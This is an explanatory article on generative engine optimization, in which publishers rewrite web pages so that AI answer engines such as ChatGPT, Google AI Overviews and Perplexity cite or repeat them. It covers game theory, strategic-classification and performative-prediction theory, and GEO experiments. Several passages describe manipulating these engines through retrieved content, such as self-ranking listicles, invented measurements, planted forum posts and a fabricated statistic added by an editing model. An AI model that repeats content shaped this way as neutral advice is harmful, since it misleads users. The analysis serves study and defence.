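# How AI answer engines and the web pages written to influence them change each other

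## What is the feedback loop between AI answers and web pages?

An AI answer engine, such as ChatGPT search, Google AI Overviews or Perplexity, searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes a single answer from them, usually with citations. The pages come from publishers, meaning anyone who gains when an engine cites their page or a person visits it, such as a newspaper, shop, software firm or hobbyist. Many publishers now rewrite their pages to influence the answers, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). The engines then write their next answers from the rewritten pages, which gives publishers a reason to rewrite again.

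*Position*, a paper by Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) on the risks of GEO, describes a shopper called Alice who asks ChatGPT for the best office chair, and a retailer called ErgoChair that hires a GEO firm to get its chairs into the answer. Suppose ChatGPT runs a search and picks eight pages, including a listicle (an article that ranks several products in a category) that puts a rival's chair first. ChatGPT recommends that chair and cites the listicle. ErgoChair's GEO firm asks the same question and reads the cited page. A week later, ErgoChair has its own listicle, with a fresh date, a table of lumbar-support measurements and ErgoChair at the top. When the next shopper asks, ChatGPT finds both listicles and names both chairs. The rival has lost ground, so it starts editing its own pages.

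The scenario is invented, but pages like these do feed real answers. Ahrefs' *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* covers 750 prompts that asked ChatGPT to recommend software, products or agencies. Recently updated "best X" lists were the most prominent type of page among the sources, and some were published by the recommended brand, which had ranked itself first. Ahrefs sells tools to search marketers, and its data cannot separate the effect of the lists from the effect of the brands' fame. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested the effect more directly. He had heard that a post on one's own website could be enough to change what these systems tell people. He tried it with a claim about his hot dog eating, and it worked, as Scientific American reports in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

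### How often AI answers appear

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, have by far the widest reach. Google said in June 2026 that they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results.

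Estimates of the share of searches that produce an AI summary vary with whose searches are counted. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives 43% or more for the United States. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports an estimate of 48% from the marketing-data firm Semrush, compared with roughly 13–20% a year earlier. That earlier range is consistent with Pew Research Center browsing data, in which 18% of Google searches in March 2025 produced a summary.

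Academic measurements range much more widely. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries that best represent real users, 17.4% of shopping keywords and 94.6% of complex questions taken from Reddit. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found AI Overviews for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026, but more than half of those queries were about sports. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions. Google will therefore probably show an AI answer for a full question and links for the name of a football team.

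Other engines matter less by this measure. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, accounted for 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data. In May 2026, only 6.8% of US ChatGPT prompts led to an answer with a citation, up from about 1.6% in June 2025. Similarweb found much higher rates for travel (about 23%) and cars (about 20%), topics where people are often planning to spend money.

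### The stages of an answer

An engine searches for pages, selects some of them, writes an answer and cites sources. In its guide for website owners, Google calls the search stage a "query fan-out", in which the model turns one question into several related searches. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds leads to further searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Wen and colleagues describe a general scheme for selection, in which the engine first gathers candidate pages with a method that takes little computation, such as keyword matching. It then ranks them by a finer relevance score and passes only the top few to the language model. The model writes an answer from those pages and what it learned in training, and the engine adds links as citations.

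A publisher can influence this process only through web pages, its own or other people's. To be eligible for Google's AI features, a page must first be in the search index and qualify to appear with a snippet. Wen and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of text that a publisher can write. A "retrieval booster" is meant to get the page selected. Its author picks wording b to maximize the average similarity Sim(q, b) over the questions q that people are likely to ask, within a length limit. A "ranking shifter" is meant to raise the product's rank or exposure in the finished answer once the model is reading the page. ErgoChair's headline, "Best office chairs for back pain", is a booster, and its table of measurements is a shifter.

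The academic studies that Wen and colleagues surveyed mostly assume that the page has already reached the model, and they optimize only the shifter. Commercial GEO firms can't assume this, so they work on both getting the page to the model and optimizing the shifter, often by placing posts on sites such as Reddit that engines already cite. An experiment that starts by giving the model the page can show how much wording affects the writing stage, but not whether the page would have reached the model otherwise.

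Publishers have the least control over the citation stage, because the engine's operator decides what a link looks like and where it leads. In May 2026, ChatGPT replaced footnote-style citations with clickable brand names. According to Similarweb, the share of ChatGPT referrals that landed on a homepage then rose from 26–29% to about 62%.

### Retrieved, cited, repeated

These stages give a publisher three kinds of success. An engine can retrieve a page without mentioning it, cite the page but take almost nothing from it, or repeat the page's claims. Advertisers and propagandists usually care about having their claims repeated.

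Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, tried to measure the gap between being cited and influencing the answer. They scored each cited page's apparent influence from 0 to 1, based on how often the answer refers to the page, how early, in how many paragraphs, and how closely the wording matches. ChatGPT cited 6.88 sources per prompt on average, Google 12.06 and Perplexity 16.35. Average influence per page was 0.27 for ChatGPT and about 0.06 for the other two. Some of that difference may arise because each page gets more space in an answer that cites fewer pages. But the number of citations can't explain all the variation, because Google cited fewer pages than Perplexity and its pages still scored slightly lower. The score also depends on resemblance, and an answer can resemble a page because both repeat common knowledge.

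Self-promoting listicles are a clear example of citations that don't help the page's owner. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), Lily Ray looked at business-software and other business-to-business brands that had published a "best" list with themselves in first place. When Google's AI answers cited such a list, they left the brand out of their recommendations about 69% of the time and named the category's established leaders. ErgoChair could pay for a listicle that ends up cited as evidence for its competitors.

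AI answers can also cite pages that do not support their claims. Xu and colleagues compared 98,020 factual claims from AI Overviews with the pages cited for them and found that 11.0% were unsupported. In most of these cases, the cited pages did not address the point; in the rest, they contradicted the claim or disagreed with each other. Counting citations is therefore a poor way to find out whose claims reach readers, although citations are the easiest thing to count.

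### What each side wants, and why one answer differs from ten links

Alice wants neutral advice. The company behind the engine wants answers good enough to bring her back, and it may also want to sell advertising. Similarweb estimates that about 26% of ChatGPT responses now contain an ad. What publishers want depends on how they earn their living. A chair maker wants sales and may not mind if nobody visits its site, as long as the answer names its chair. A campaign group wants its version of events repeated, and a research institute may want to build its reputation by being cited. A news site that relies on display advertising needs people to visit, and it can lose visits when the AI answer already satisfies readers. At least half of the pages cited in AI Overviews carry display ads, according to Xu and colleagues.

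When a search engine returns a ranked list of links, the reader chooses which to open, so the publisher in fourth place still gets some visitors, who read its case in its own words. An AI answer merges the sources before the reader can choose among them. The median AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' sample cited eight references, while the typical summary in Pew Research Center's 2025 data was 67 words long, so most sources can contribute a phrase at best.

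In a list of search results, publishers compete to match a fixed query, but under an answer engine they compete to match an answer that the engine builds partly from their own pages, as Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*. A rival's edit can therefore change the answer they are trying to match, even when the question and every other page stay the same. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews changed their sources between two runs of the same query more than ordinary results did, so a publisher who tests an edit by asking once may be seeing chance variation rather than the edit's effect.

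### GEO and search engine optimization

GEO means changing or placing web content so that answer engines cite it or repeat its claims. Search engine optimization (SEO), which is older, aims for a higher position in the list of links. Whether the two are really different is disputed. In May 2026, Google announced a guide to AI features in Search, promising to correct misconceptions about GEO (Google, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal, Google describes the work in the guide as "optimizing for the search experience, and thus still SEO". Google also tells site owners to ignore several popular tactics: creating special files for AI systems, splitting text into small chunks, rewriting content for machines, and planting inauthentic mentions around the web.

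Google knows its own retrieval system, and a page outside its index has no chance of being cited. But it also has an interest in discouraging tricks, and its advice covers only Google. The measurements suggest that a good search rank only partly carries over to AI answers. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either an AI Overview or the ordinary first-page results for the same query appeared in both. In Xu and colleagues' data, 29.8% of the cited domains were missing from the first page. Query fan-out may reconcile this with Google's account, since a page can rank well for one of the hidden searches and badly for the question the user typed. But SEO has no counterpart to the writing stage, where a page that the engine has already selected can still gain or lose visibility.

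GEO can be honest. An honest source is a page whose content nobody has altered to make it appear better than it is, so a page remains honest when its publisher adds a missing measurement or clarifies a paragraph. But a false measurement may influence AI answers just as much as a true one.

Anyone who edits a page to influence AI answers needs to see the result. GEO firms repeatedly put the same questions to live engines and track who gets mentioned. Google now supplies some of this feedback too. On December 1, 2026, Southern reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, shows clicks and click-through rates from both features.

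### The loop as a game

Researchers describe the contest between publishers with game theory because each publisher's best page depends on what the others publish. Dekel and colleagues define a publisher's payoff as its share of the engine's attribution minus a penalty that grows the more the page differs from what its author originally wanted to write.

An example with invented numbers shows how the other terms work. Two chair makers share one unit of exposure, and each can publish a plain product page or a self-praising listicle that costs 0.1 to produce. If both choose the same kind of page, each gets half the exposure. If only one publishes a listicle, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. Each maker's payoff is its exposure minus any production cost, so with two plain pages both get 0.5. When the first maker switches to a listicle, its payoff rises to 0.7 and its rival's drops to 0.2.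 The rival then switches too, and both end at 0.4. Neither will return to a plain page alone, because its payoff would fall to 0.2.

A best response is the change that gives a publisher its highest payoff against the others' current pages. It is easy to find with two options but hard to find among the thousands of possible edits to a real page. In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) therefore make a weaker assumption, better-response dynamics, in which publishers move one at a time and each move only has to raise the mover's own payoff. The process stops at a pure Nash equilibrium, a set of pages from which no single publisher gains by changing its own. Pure means that each publisher settles on one page instead of choosing at random. Two listicles are such an equilibrium here, although both makers earned more before they started. Some games have no pure Nash equilibrium,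 so publishers never stop rewriting their pages.

The example also separates three questions that discussions of GEO tend to treat as one: whether the web changes in response to AI answers, whether those changes settle or publishers keep reacting to one another, and whether the engine's designer can improve the outcome if they settle. The first is hard to measure because web pages change for many other reasons. If an engine gave each chair maker half the exposure regardless of what it published, neither would gain from switching to a listicle, since that would lower its payoff from 0.5 to 0.4. But neither would gain from improving its product page either. A designer has to reward improvements that help Alice without rewarding those that only appear to help her. Stability alone does not achieve that. In simulations, Dekel and colleagues found that rules under which publishers settle down sometimes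 leave publishers and users, taken together, worse off than rules under which publishers may not settle.

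## What do strategic classification and performative prediction say about it?

Two branches of machine-learning theory cover models that change the thing they measure. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects spend money or effort to change their observable features and get a better decision. Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data later used to judge them. The standard examples are school admissions and bank loans, but both theories also describe parts of the loop between publishers and answer engines. ErgoChair's new listicle is a changed feature, and an engine that updates itself on a web full of such listicles learns from data it helped to produce.

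### Rules that people can see coming

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that parents who knew about the policy could buy an attic full of unread books. The number of books would then no longer predict much about how well a child would do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

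They turn the problem into a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) anyone with features x. The Contestant sees the rule and may change x to some y at a cost c(x, y), choosing the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant who would be rejected will change x if a change that wins acceptance costs less than 2. The Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision on the altered features is the right decision for the original ones. Because the Jury knows the costs, it can work out how the Contestant will respond and choose its rule accordingly.

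Suppose an engine wants to cite chair pages whose real quality is above 5. Making a page look one point better costs its publisher $1, and a citation is worth $2 to the publisher. If the engine sets the bar at 5, every page above 3 will get in. If it anticipates the padding and sets the bar at 7, the publisher of a page at 5.1 will pay $1.90 to pass, while the publisher of a page at 4.9 would have to pay $2.10 and won't. The engine then gets exactly the pages it wanted, but publishers of good pages between 5 and 7 have to pay for padding they should not need.

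The calculation is easy because the cost depends on a single number. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues prove a similar result for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is one number for the destination minus another for the starting point, or zero if the difference is negative. For these costs, their fast algorithm learns a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method works in all cases unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability a strong and "somewhat unrealistic" requirement.

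The approach has some support from real data. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with simulated gaming. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the gaming was slight and their estimate of what spammers would lose by gaming it was wrong. Spammers do have something to lose, because a message meant to spread a malicious link is useless without the link. A chair maker who invents a lumbar-support measurement makes no such sacrifice. If a false table is as easy to write as a true one, no threshold can separate the two.

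Engines keep their rules secret, but Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust defence. Rules leak, and outsiders can often learn them by watching the decisions they produce. GEO firms do this when they ask ChatGPT the same question a hundred times.

### Gaming and real improvement

In the Jury's game, every change is a trick, because the right decision depends only on the original features. But if an engine rewards measurements, ErgoChair might actually measure its chairs, or build better ones. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models both tricks and real improvements. Its example is a restaurant on a review site that ranks by ratings and number of visits. Paying for good reviews raises only the restaurant's ratings, and paying people to check in raises only its visit count, while serving better food raises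 both.

In the model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, and the evaluator sees only the features. The evaluator wants a scoring rule that makes the agent choose particular actions.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ErgoChair has one unit of effort and the engine can score two features: the detail of the measurements and the number of mentions on other sites. Inventing measurements raises the first feature by 1. Planting forum posts raises the second by 1. Testing and improving the chair raises each by 0.6. If the engine scores only the measurements, inventing them earns 1 point and improving the chair earns 0.6, so ErgoChair invents them. If the engine adds the two features, improving the chair earns 1.2 points and either trick, or any mixture of the two, earns 1, so ErgoChair improves its chair.

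If the real work raised each feature by only 0.4, ErgoChair could split its effort between the two tricks and raise both by 0.5. The tricks would then beat the real work on every feature the engine can see, and no rule that rewards higher features could induce ErgoChair to do the real work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of swap is the only obstacle. If an agent cannot improve its features by moving effort from wanted actions to unwanted ones, some rule will induce the wanted effort, and a weighted sum of the features is enough. An engine can therefore gain more from finding a feature that is hard to fake than from using a better formula to combine the features it has.

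*On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension by Harris and colleagues in which real improvements carry over to later rounds, while gaming has to start again each round. The evaluator can then induce a wider range of good behaviour. The extension fits some kinds of GEO better than others. A chair maker can cite a real test for years, but a fake review also stays on the web until somebody removes it.

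A publisher's incentive to game the engine also depends on how close its page already is to being selected. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models agents who can either manipulate, which takes less effort but may fail, or improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work. Agents just below the threshold choose to manipulate. The relative effort and effectiveness of the two options determine the overall pattern, and moving the threshold only changes which agents fall into each group. If publishers behave the same way, pages that narrowly miss selection are the most likely to contain tricks, however strict the engine becomes.

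All of this makes the large assumption that the engine's designer knows which actions improve the product. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) proves that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a nontrivial causal inference problem. For example, pages with measurement tables may describe better chairs today because careful firms both test their chairs and publish the results. Past data can show that correlation without showing what would happen if every firm added a table. Training an engine only to predict quality from pages does not favor features that cause quality over features that merely accompany it.

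### When the model keeps learning

Strategic classification usually treats the rule as a single decision made in advance. In practice, companies retrain their models when the data change, and the data then change again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of this process. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even though the customer has done nothing strategic. The theory would also cover a news site that closes because it lost its readers to AI answers.

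Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside a model. Perdomo and colleagues introduce a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that appear once people have reacted to θ. For an engine that learns how to rank pages, D(θ) would describe all the pages that publishers produce under ranking model θ, together with the facts about the products. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, meaning its error, on one data point z, then the "performative risk" is its average loss on the data it brings about:

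PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate model is judged on the web as it would change in response to that model. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the stable one has brought about, with the web held fixed. In strategic classification, the performative optimum is the rule the Jury would choose by anticipating the Contestant.

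*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why most of the research concerns stability. An engineer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on its own data and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, the engineer would have to know how the world would react to every alternative. For an answer engine, that would mean knowing what publishers would have written under rankings that nobody deployed.

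Retraining leads to a stable model under three conditions. First, if two models differ by 1, the data they induce may differ by at most ε, the sensitivity. The earth mover's distance measures this difference in the data as the least average distance one must shift the data to turn one distribution into the other. Second, the loss must be smooth, with a constant β that limits how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. Third, the loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least γ.

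Suppose two versions of the model differ by 1. Their data differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βε. If the loss is bowl-shaped with curvature γ, this moves its lowest point by at most βε/γ, so the two versions differ by at most that much after retraining. If this ratio is below 1 (ε < γ/β), every round brings the model closer to a single stable point. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds would shrink the distance to that point about a thousandfold.

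Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is not met. When all of them are met, the stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. So when reactions are weak, retraining settles close to the best model. In a simulation with 18,357 credit records where applicants could alter three of ten features, retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large.

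### A worked example

The following example is an illustration made for the purpose, and its numbers do not describe any real engine. Chairs have a quality q with mean 0 and variance 1. The engine cannot see q, so it reads a signal s from each chair's page and estimates the quality as w × s, where w is the weight it puts on the signal. Publishers exaggerate more when the engine relies more on the signal:

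s = q + w g

Here g is a publisher's ability to game the engine. It is independent of q and has mean 0 and variance V. The mean is 0 because only differences between publishers do harm. If everyone exaggerated equally, the engine could subtract the same amount from every page.

After publishers have reacted to a weight w, the signal has variance 1 + Vw², and its covariance with quality is 1. An engineer who fits a new weight by least squares divides the covariance by the variance:

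w′ = 1 / (1 + Vw²)

With V = 2, an engine that trusts pages completely starts at w = 1. After publishers respond, the next fit lowers w to 0.33. Publishers then have less reason to exaggerate, so their pages become more informative and the following fit raises w to 0.82. The weight then moves to 0.43, then to 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.59, where the average squared error is 0.41.

The best weight, however, is lower than 0.59. Once publishers have reacted, the loss is (1 − w)² + Vw⁴, which for V = 2 is lowest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.375. Refitting takes the amount of exaggeration as fixed, while an engineer who minimizes the loss after reactions accounts for the fact that a lower weight also discourages exaggeration. To stay at 0.5, the engineer would have to avoid refitting, because a fit to the pages that exist at that weight would give 0.67.

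| Variance of gaming ability (V) | Stable weight (loss) | Best weight (loss) | Refitting on the newest pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 (0.32) | 0.59 (0.29) | settles |
| 2 | 0.59 (0.41) | 0.50 (0.375) | settles |
| 10 | 0.39 (0.61) | 0.32 (0.57) | swings between 0.89 and 0.11 |

Above V = 4, refitting never settles unless it happens to start exactly at the stable weight. Near that weight, each refit multiplies the remaining error by −2(1 − w). The minus sign makes the weight overshoot from side to side, and the overshoot grows when the stable weight is below 0.5, which happens when V is above 4. (Squared error is not strongly convex for every single page, so the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not strictly cover this example. The limit at V = 4 comes from the example's own equation.)

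With V = 10, the engine first gives the signal a weight of 0.89. Publishers respond by exaggerating heavily, and the loss reaches 6.2, although ignoring the pages altogether would give a loss of only 1. The engine then cuts the weight to 0.11. Publishers stop exaggerating, so the next fit returns the weight to 0.89. Until publishers react to that update, the loss is only 0.11, so an engineer who tested the new version only on existing pages would think it worked well.

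### Stability when reactions are strong

Strong reactions can rule out a stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is high and 1 if it is low. With retraining, the prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable model exists, it may be very hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding one is PPAD-hard when βε/γ is above 1. As with computing Nash equilibria, nobody knows a fast general method for doing this.

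In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both problems by letting the designer choose at random among several models. They use "no-regret" algorithms, which update a model round by round. The regret after T rounds is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. In a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

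Farina and Perdomo prove that if a designer runs a no-regret algorithm and then picks at random from the T models it produced, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret divided by T. This means that no fixed model would have done better by more than that error on the data the mixture brought about. The proof needs no assumption about how people react, because the guarantees of no-regret algorithms hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and publishers who react to a ranking are no worse than that opponent. The rest of the proof shows that differences between the sampled data and their expected values cancel out on average.

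One such algorithm, for strongly convex losses, is to refit on all the data ever collected instead of only the latest batch. In the 0-or-1 example, the predictions then approach 1/2, which is the optimal answer. The same change steadies the weights in the illustration with V = 10. If the engine fits each new weight to the pages from every past round, the weights run 1, 0.09, 0.17, 0.22, 0.27, 0.30 and rise slowly towards 0.39. Even when publishers are doing little to influence the engine, its data still show how they responded when the weight was high.

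The result suggests that endless swings are avoidable, but stability doesn't guarantee a low loss. The loss at a weight of 0.39 is 0.61, compared with 0.57 at the best weight. The gap is far larger in some other problems, and Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with worst cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible performative risk. An engine could be perfectly stable even if the pages it reads are junk, as long as no other way of reading them worked better.

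### How far an engine can steer

How much any of this matters depends on how strongly publishers react to an engine. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure it. Describe each participant u by data z(u), and let z_f(u) be what the data would have been if the firm had taken action f. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

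P = the maximum over f of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

In one of their examples, the participants are video creators, and the data are the length, type and description of their videos. The platform has power over them to the extent that a new ranking would change what they make. For an answer engine, the participants would be publishers and the data would be their pages. In the worked example, changing the weight from w to w′ moves each page's signal by the size of that change times the size of g, so the engine has more power over publishers who are better at gaming.

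The measure also bounds how much a firm can gain by planning for reactions. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where L is again the rate at which the loss changes with the data. An engine that nobody writes for can therefore ignore such reactions, but Google cannot safely assume that nobody writes for it.

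In their model, a monopolist can make participants spend up to the full benefit its service offers over the alternatives, but when two firms offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero. With many small firms that share the same goal, the equilibrium approaches the stable point of a one-firm market rather than its optimal point. If the engine in the V = 2 example were split into many small ones, each would drift towards 0.59, because none could discourage much gaming by lowering its own weight. If they all agreed to use 0.5, they would have a monopolist's power and its lower loss. More competition between engines could therefore leave more gaming on the web, at least in this simple model.

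In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in ordinary online search through searchers' clicks. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results at random, for example by swapping the first two links or hiding the advertisements. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google. When the top Google result moved down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On searches with a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes above the results reduced its clicks by 66%.

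The researchers recruited people they trusted and contacted themselves, so the participants may not represent searchers in general. But the European Commission had reported a similar-sized effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, as part of its case against Google over shopping results. The extension made only modest changes, so the figures are lower bounds on what Google could do.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that all the rankings they tried were therefore close to performatively stable. Judging a ranking only by which link people click most would confirm nearly any order. Google's top result did get more clicks in first place than the other results got when the extension moved them there, so Google's order was better than the alternatives in that respect. Making that comparison required an experiment,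 because passive click records would not have been enough.

The experiment measured how readers react within seconds, not what publishers write over the following months. Measuring how publishers react would require comparing the pages that similar publishers produce under different rules. The clicks do show how much publishers can lose, since a rule that moves a site from first place to second takes away almost half its traffic from that search.

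### How well the theory fits answer engines

An engine may not retrain its ranker every time the web changes. If the ranker stays fixed, the results on whether retraining converges do not apply, although the answers still change as the engine finds new pages. The distinction between performance before and after publishers react still applies. In the V = 2 example, an engine that keeps w at 1 has no error on the original pages and a loss of 2 once publishers respond, twice the loss from ignoring them. Strategic classification fits a fixed ranker better than a constantly retrained one, because it assumes that the designer commits to one rule.

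Competition among publishers causes more trouble for these models. The Jury can accept every Contestant who qualifies, but an AI answer has limited room, so ErgoChair and its rival may keep reacting to each other even if the engine doesn't change. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption fails if publishers can settle into several different arrangements or never settle, and then the convergence condition and the bound on the distance to the optimum no longer apply.

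One version of Farina and Perdomo's result holds even when the data in each round depends in any way on the whole history of models. A no-regret algorithm still does about as well as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. The result also covers several learners at once, which is useful here because ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity all influence the web. Earlier work by Narang and colleagues required the square root of the sum of the squares of the learners' ratios βε/γ to be below 1. Two engines with ratios of 0.6 would meet that condition, at 0.85, but adding a third would raise the total to 1.04. The no-regret result has no such limit, but it concerns the engines' models and does not imply that publishers ever stop rewriting their pages.

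Text also does not fit these models well, because they assume smooth features. A small change to a ranker can move a page from ninth place to eighth and into the answer, and a publisher can respond by replacing the whole page in an afternoon. Nobody knows ε for such a system, or even whether it is finite. The no-regret theorem allows jumps in the data, but the algorithms that Farina and Perdomo use to apply it mostly rely on convex losses, which the language model inside an engine does not have. So the theorem shows that strong reactions do not rule out stability, but not that any current engine achieves it. The idea behind Kleinberg and Raghavan's test applies better to text. If faking a page beats honest work on everything the engine can observe, rewarding those observations will not produce honest work.

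Finally, publishers see the rule only through its outputs. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) fits this situation because it lets the data react to a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Two engines that give the same answers then produce the same web, however different they are inside. But publishers can still guess wrongly about what the answers reward. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies agents who do not fully understand a rule because it is complex or proprietary. Their uncertainty does not remove the incentive to game the rule, but it makes the Jury's calculation unreliable. In the earlier example with a bar at 7, a good page at 5.1 was supposed to add 1.9 of padding and pass. If its publisher thinks the bar is at 7.5, the publisher will give up and the engine will lose a good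 page. If the publisher thinks the bar is at 6.5, it will add only 1.4 and the page will be rejected.

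## How far can the author of a page change an AI answer?

The loop between publishers and answer engines depends on publishers having some influence, because they would soon stop rewriting pages if it didn't change the answers. The best-known estimate of that influence, 40%, comes from the paper that named GEO.

### Where the 40% came from

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) built a simple answer engine. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results, and it wrote an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it in one of nine ways, and asked the question again.

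Their main metric, the position-adjusted word count, measures how much of the answer cites a given page, with more weight on the beginning:

score = sum of [words in s × e^(−position of s / number of sentences)] / words in the answer,

where the sum covers every sentence s that cites the page. In an answer with four sentences of equal length, the first counts about twice as much as the last. The researchers scaled the scores so that the five pages added up to 100. An unedited page scored 19.3 on average, close to the 20 that an equal split would give.

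| Edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| No edit | 19.3 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 |
| Repeat words from the query | 17.7 |

The 40% is a relative increase. The weighted share of the text rose from 19.3 to 27.2, or about eight points out of 100.

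Martinez (2026) surveys 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and concludes that they do not support the figure as a general promise. The figure leaves out the search stage, because the model already had the edited page. Nobody measured clicks or checked whether readers pay more attention to the top of an answer. The edits also did not have to be true. In one of the paper's examples, the editing model added a "staggering 70%" rise in the use of robots to a sentence that had contained no number. Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the test on Perplexity, where quotations raised the score by about a fifth. But as Martinez points out, they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them either.

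Martinez splits the probability that an engine cites a page into three parts:

P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT searches the web for half of all questions about chairs, retrieves ErgoChair's page in 10% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the time once retrieved. The page is then cited in 1% of answers about chairs. An edit that raises the citation rate by 40%, from 20% to 28%, brings the total to 1.4%. But if the same edit also halves the page's chance of being retrieved, the total falls to 0.7%, which is lower than before the edit.

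Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a simulated search pipeline with 171,003 documents. Rewriting the body text of pages there made them about 9% less likely to appear in the top 20 search results, and final citations fell by 6%. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduces AutoGEO, a more sophisticated rewriting method that learns an engine's preferences. AutoGEO outperformed earlier edits in the paper's own tests, but applying it to the body text alone in SAGEO Arena could cause even larger losses.

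### When competitors make the same edits

General-purpose edits have a poor record even when the answer engine is given the page. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits, and two new ones, on more than 1,900 queries covering shop products, video games, books, news, debates and general web questions. The researchers again supplied the pages, but they measured how much earlier the answer cited a page after the edit.

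Only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendations and none in question answering. No edit worked when the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, though both models are small and now old. Adding statistics, which did well in the GEO experiment, moved pages down by about half a place on web questions and 0.8 of a place on debates. The results differ partly because the two experiments used different metrics, and a model can write more about a page without citing it earlier.

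The best edit put a summary written for language models at the top of the page. It raised shop products by an average of 0.36 places, but 61% of them did not move and 13% fell. Moving an unedited product to the top of the list that the model read raised it by 2.77 places, almost eight times as much, so the order in which a search system delivers pages mattered more than the best rewriting.

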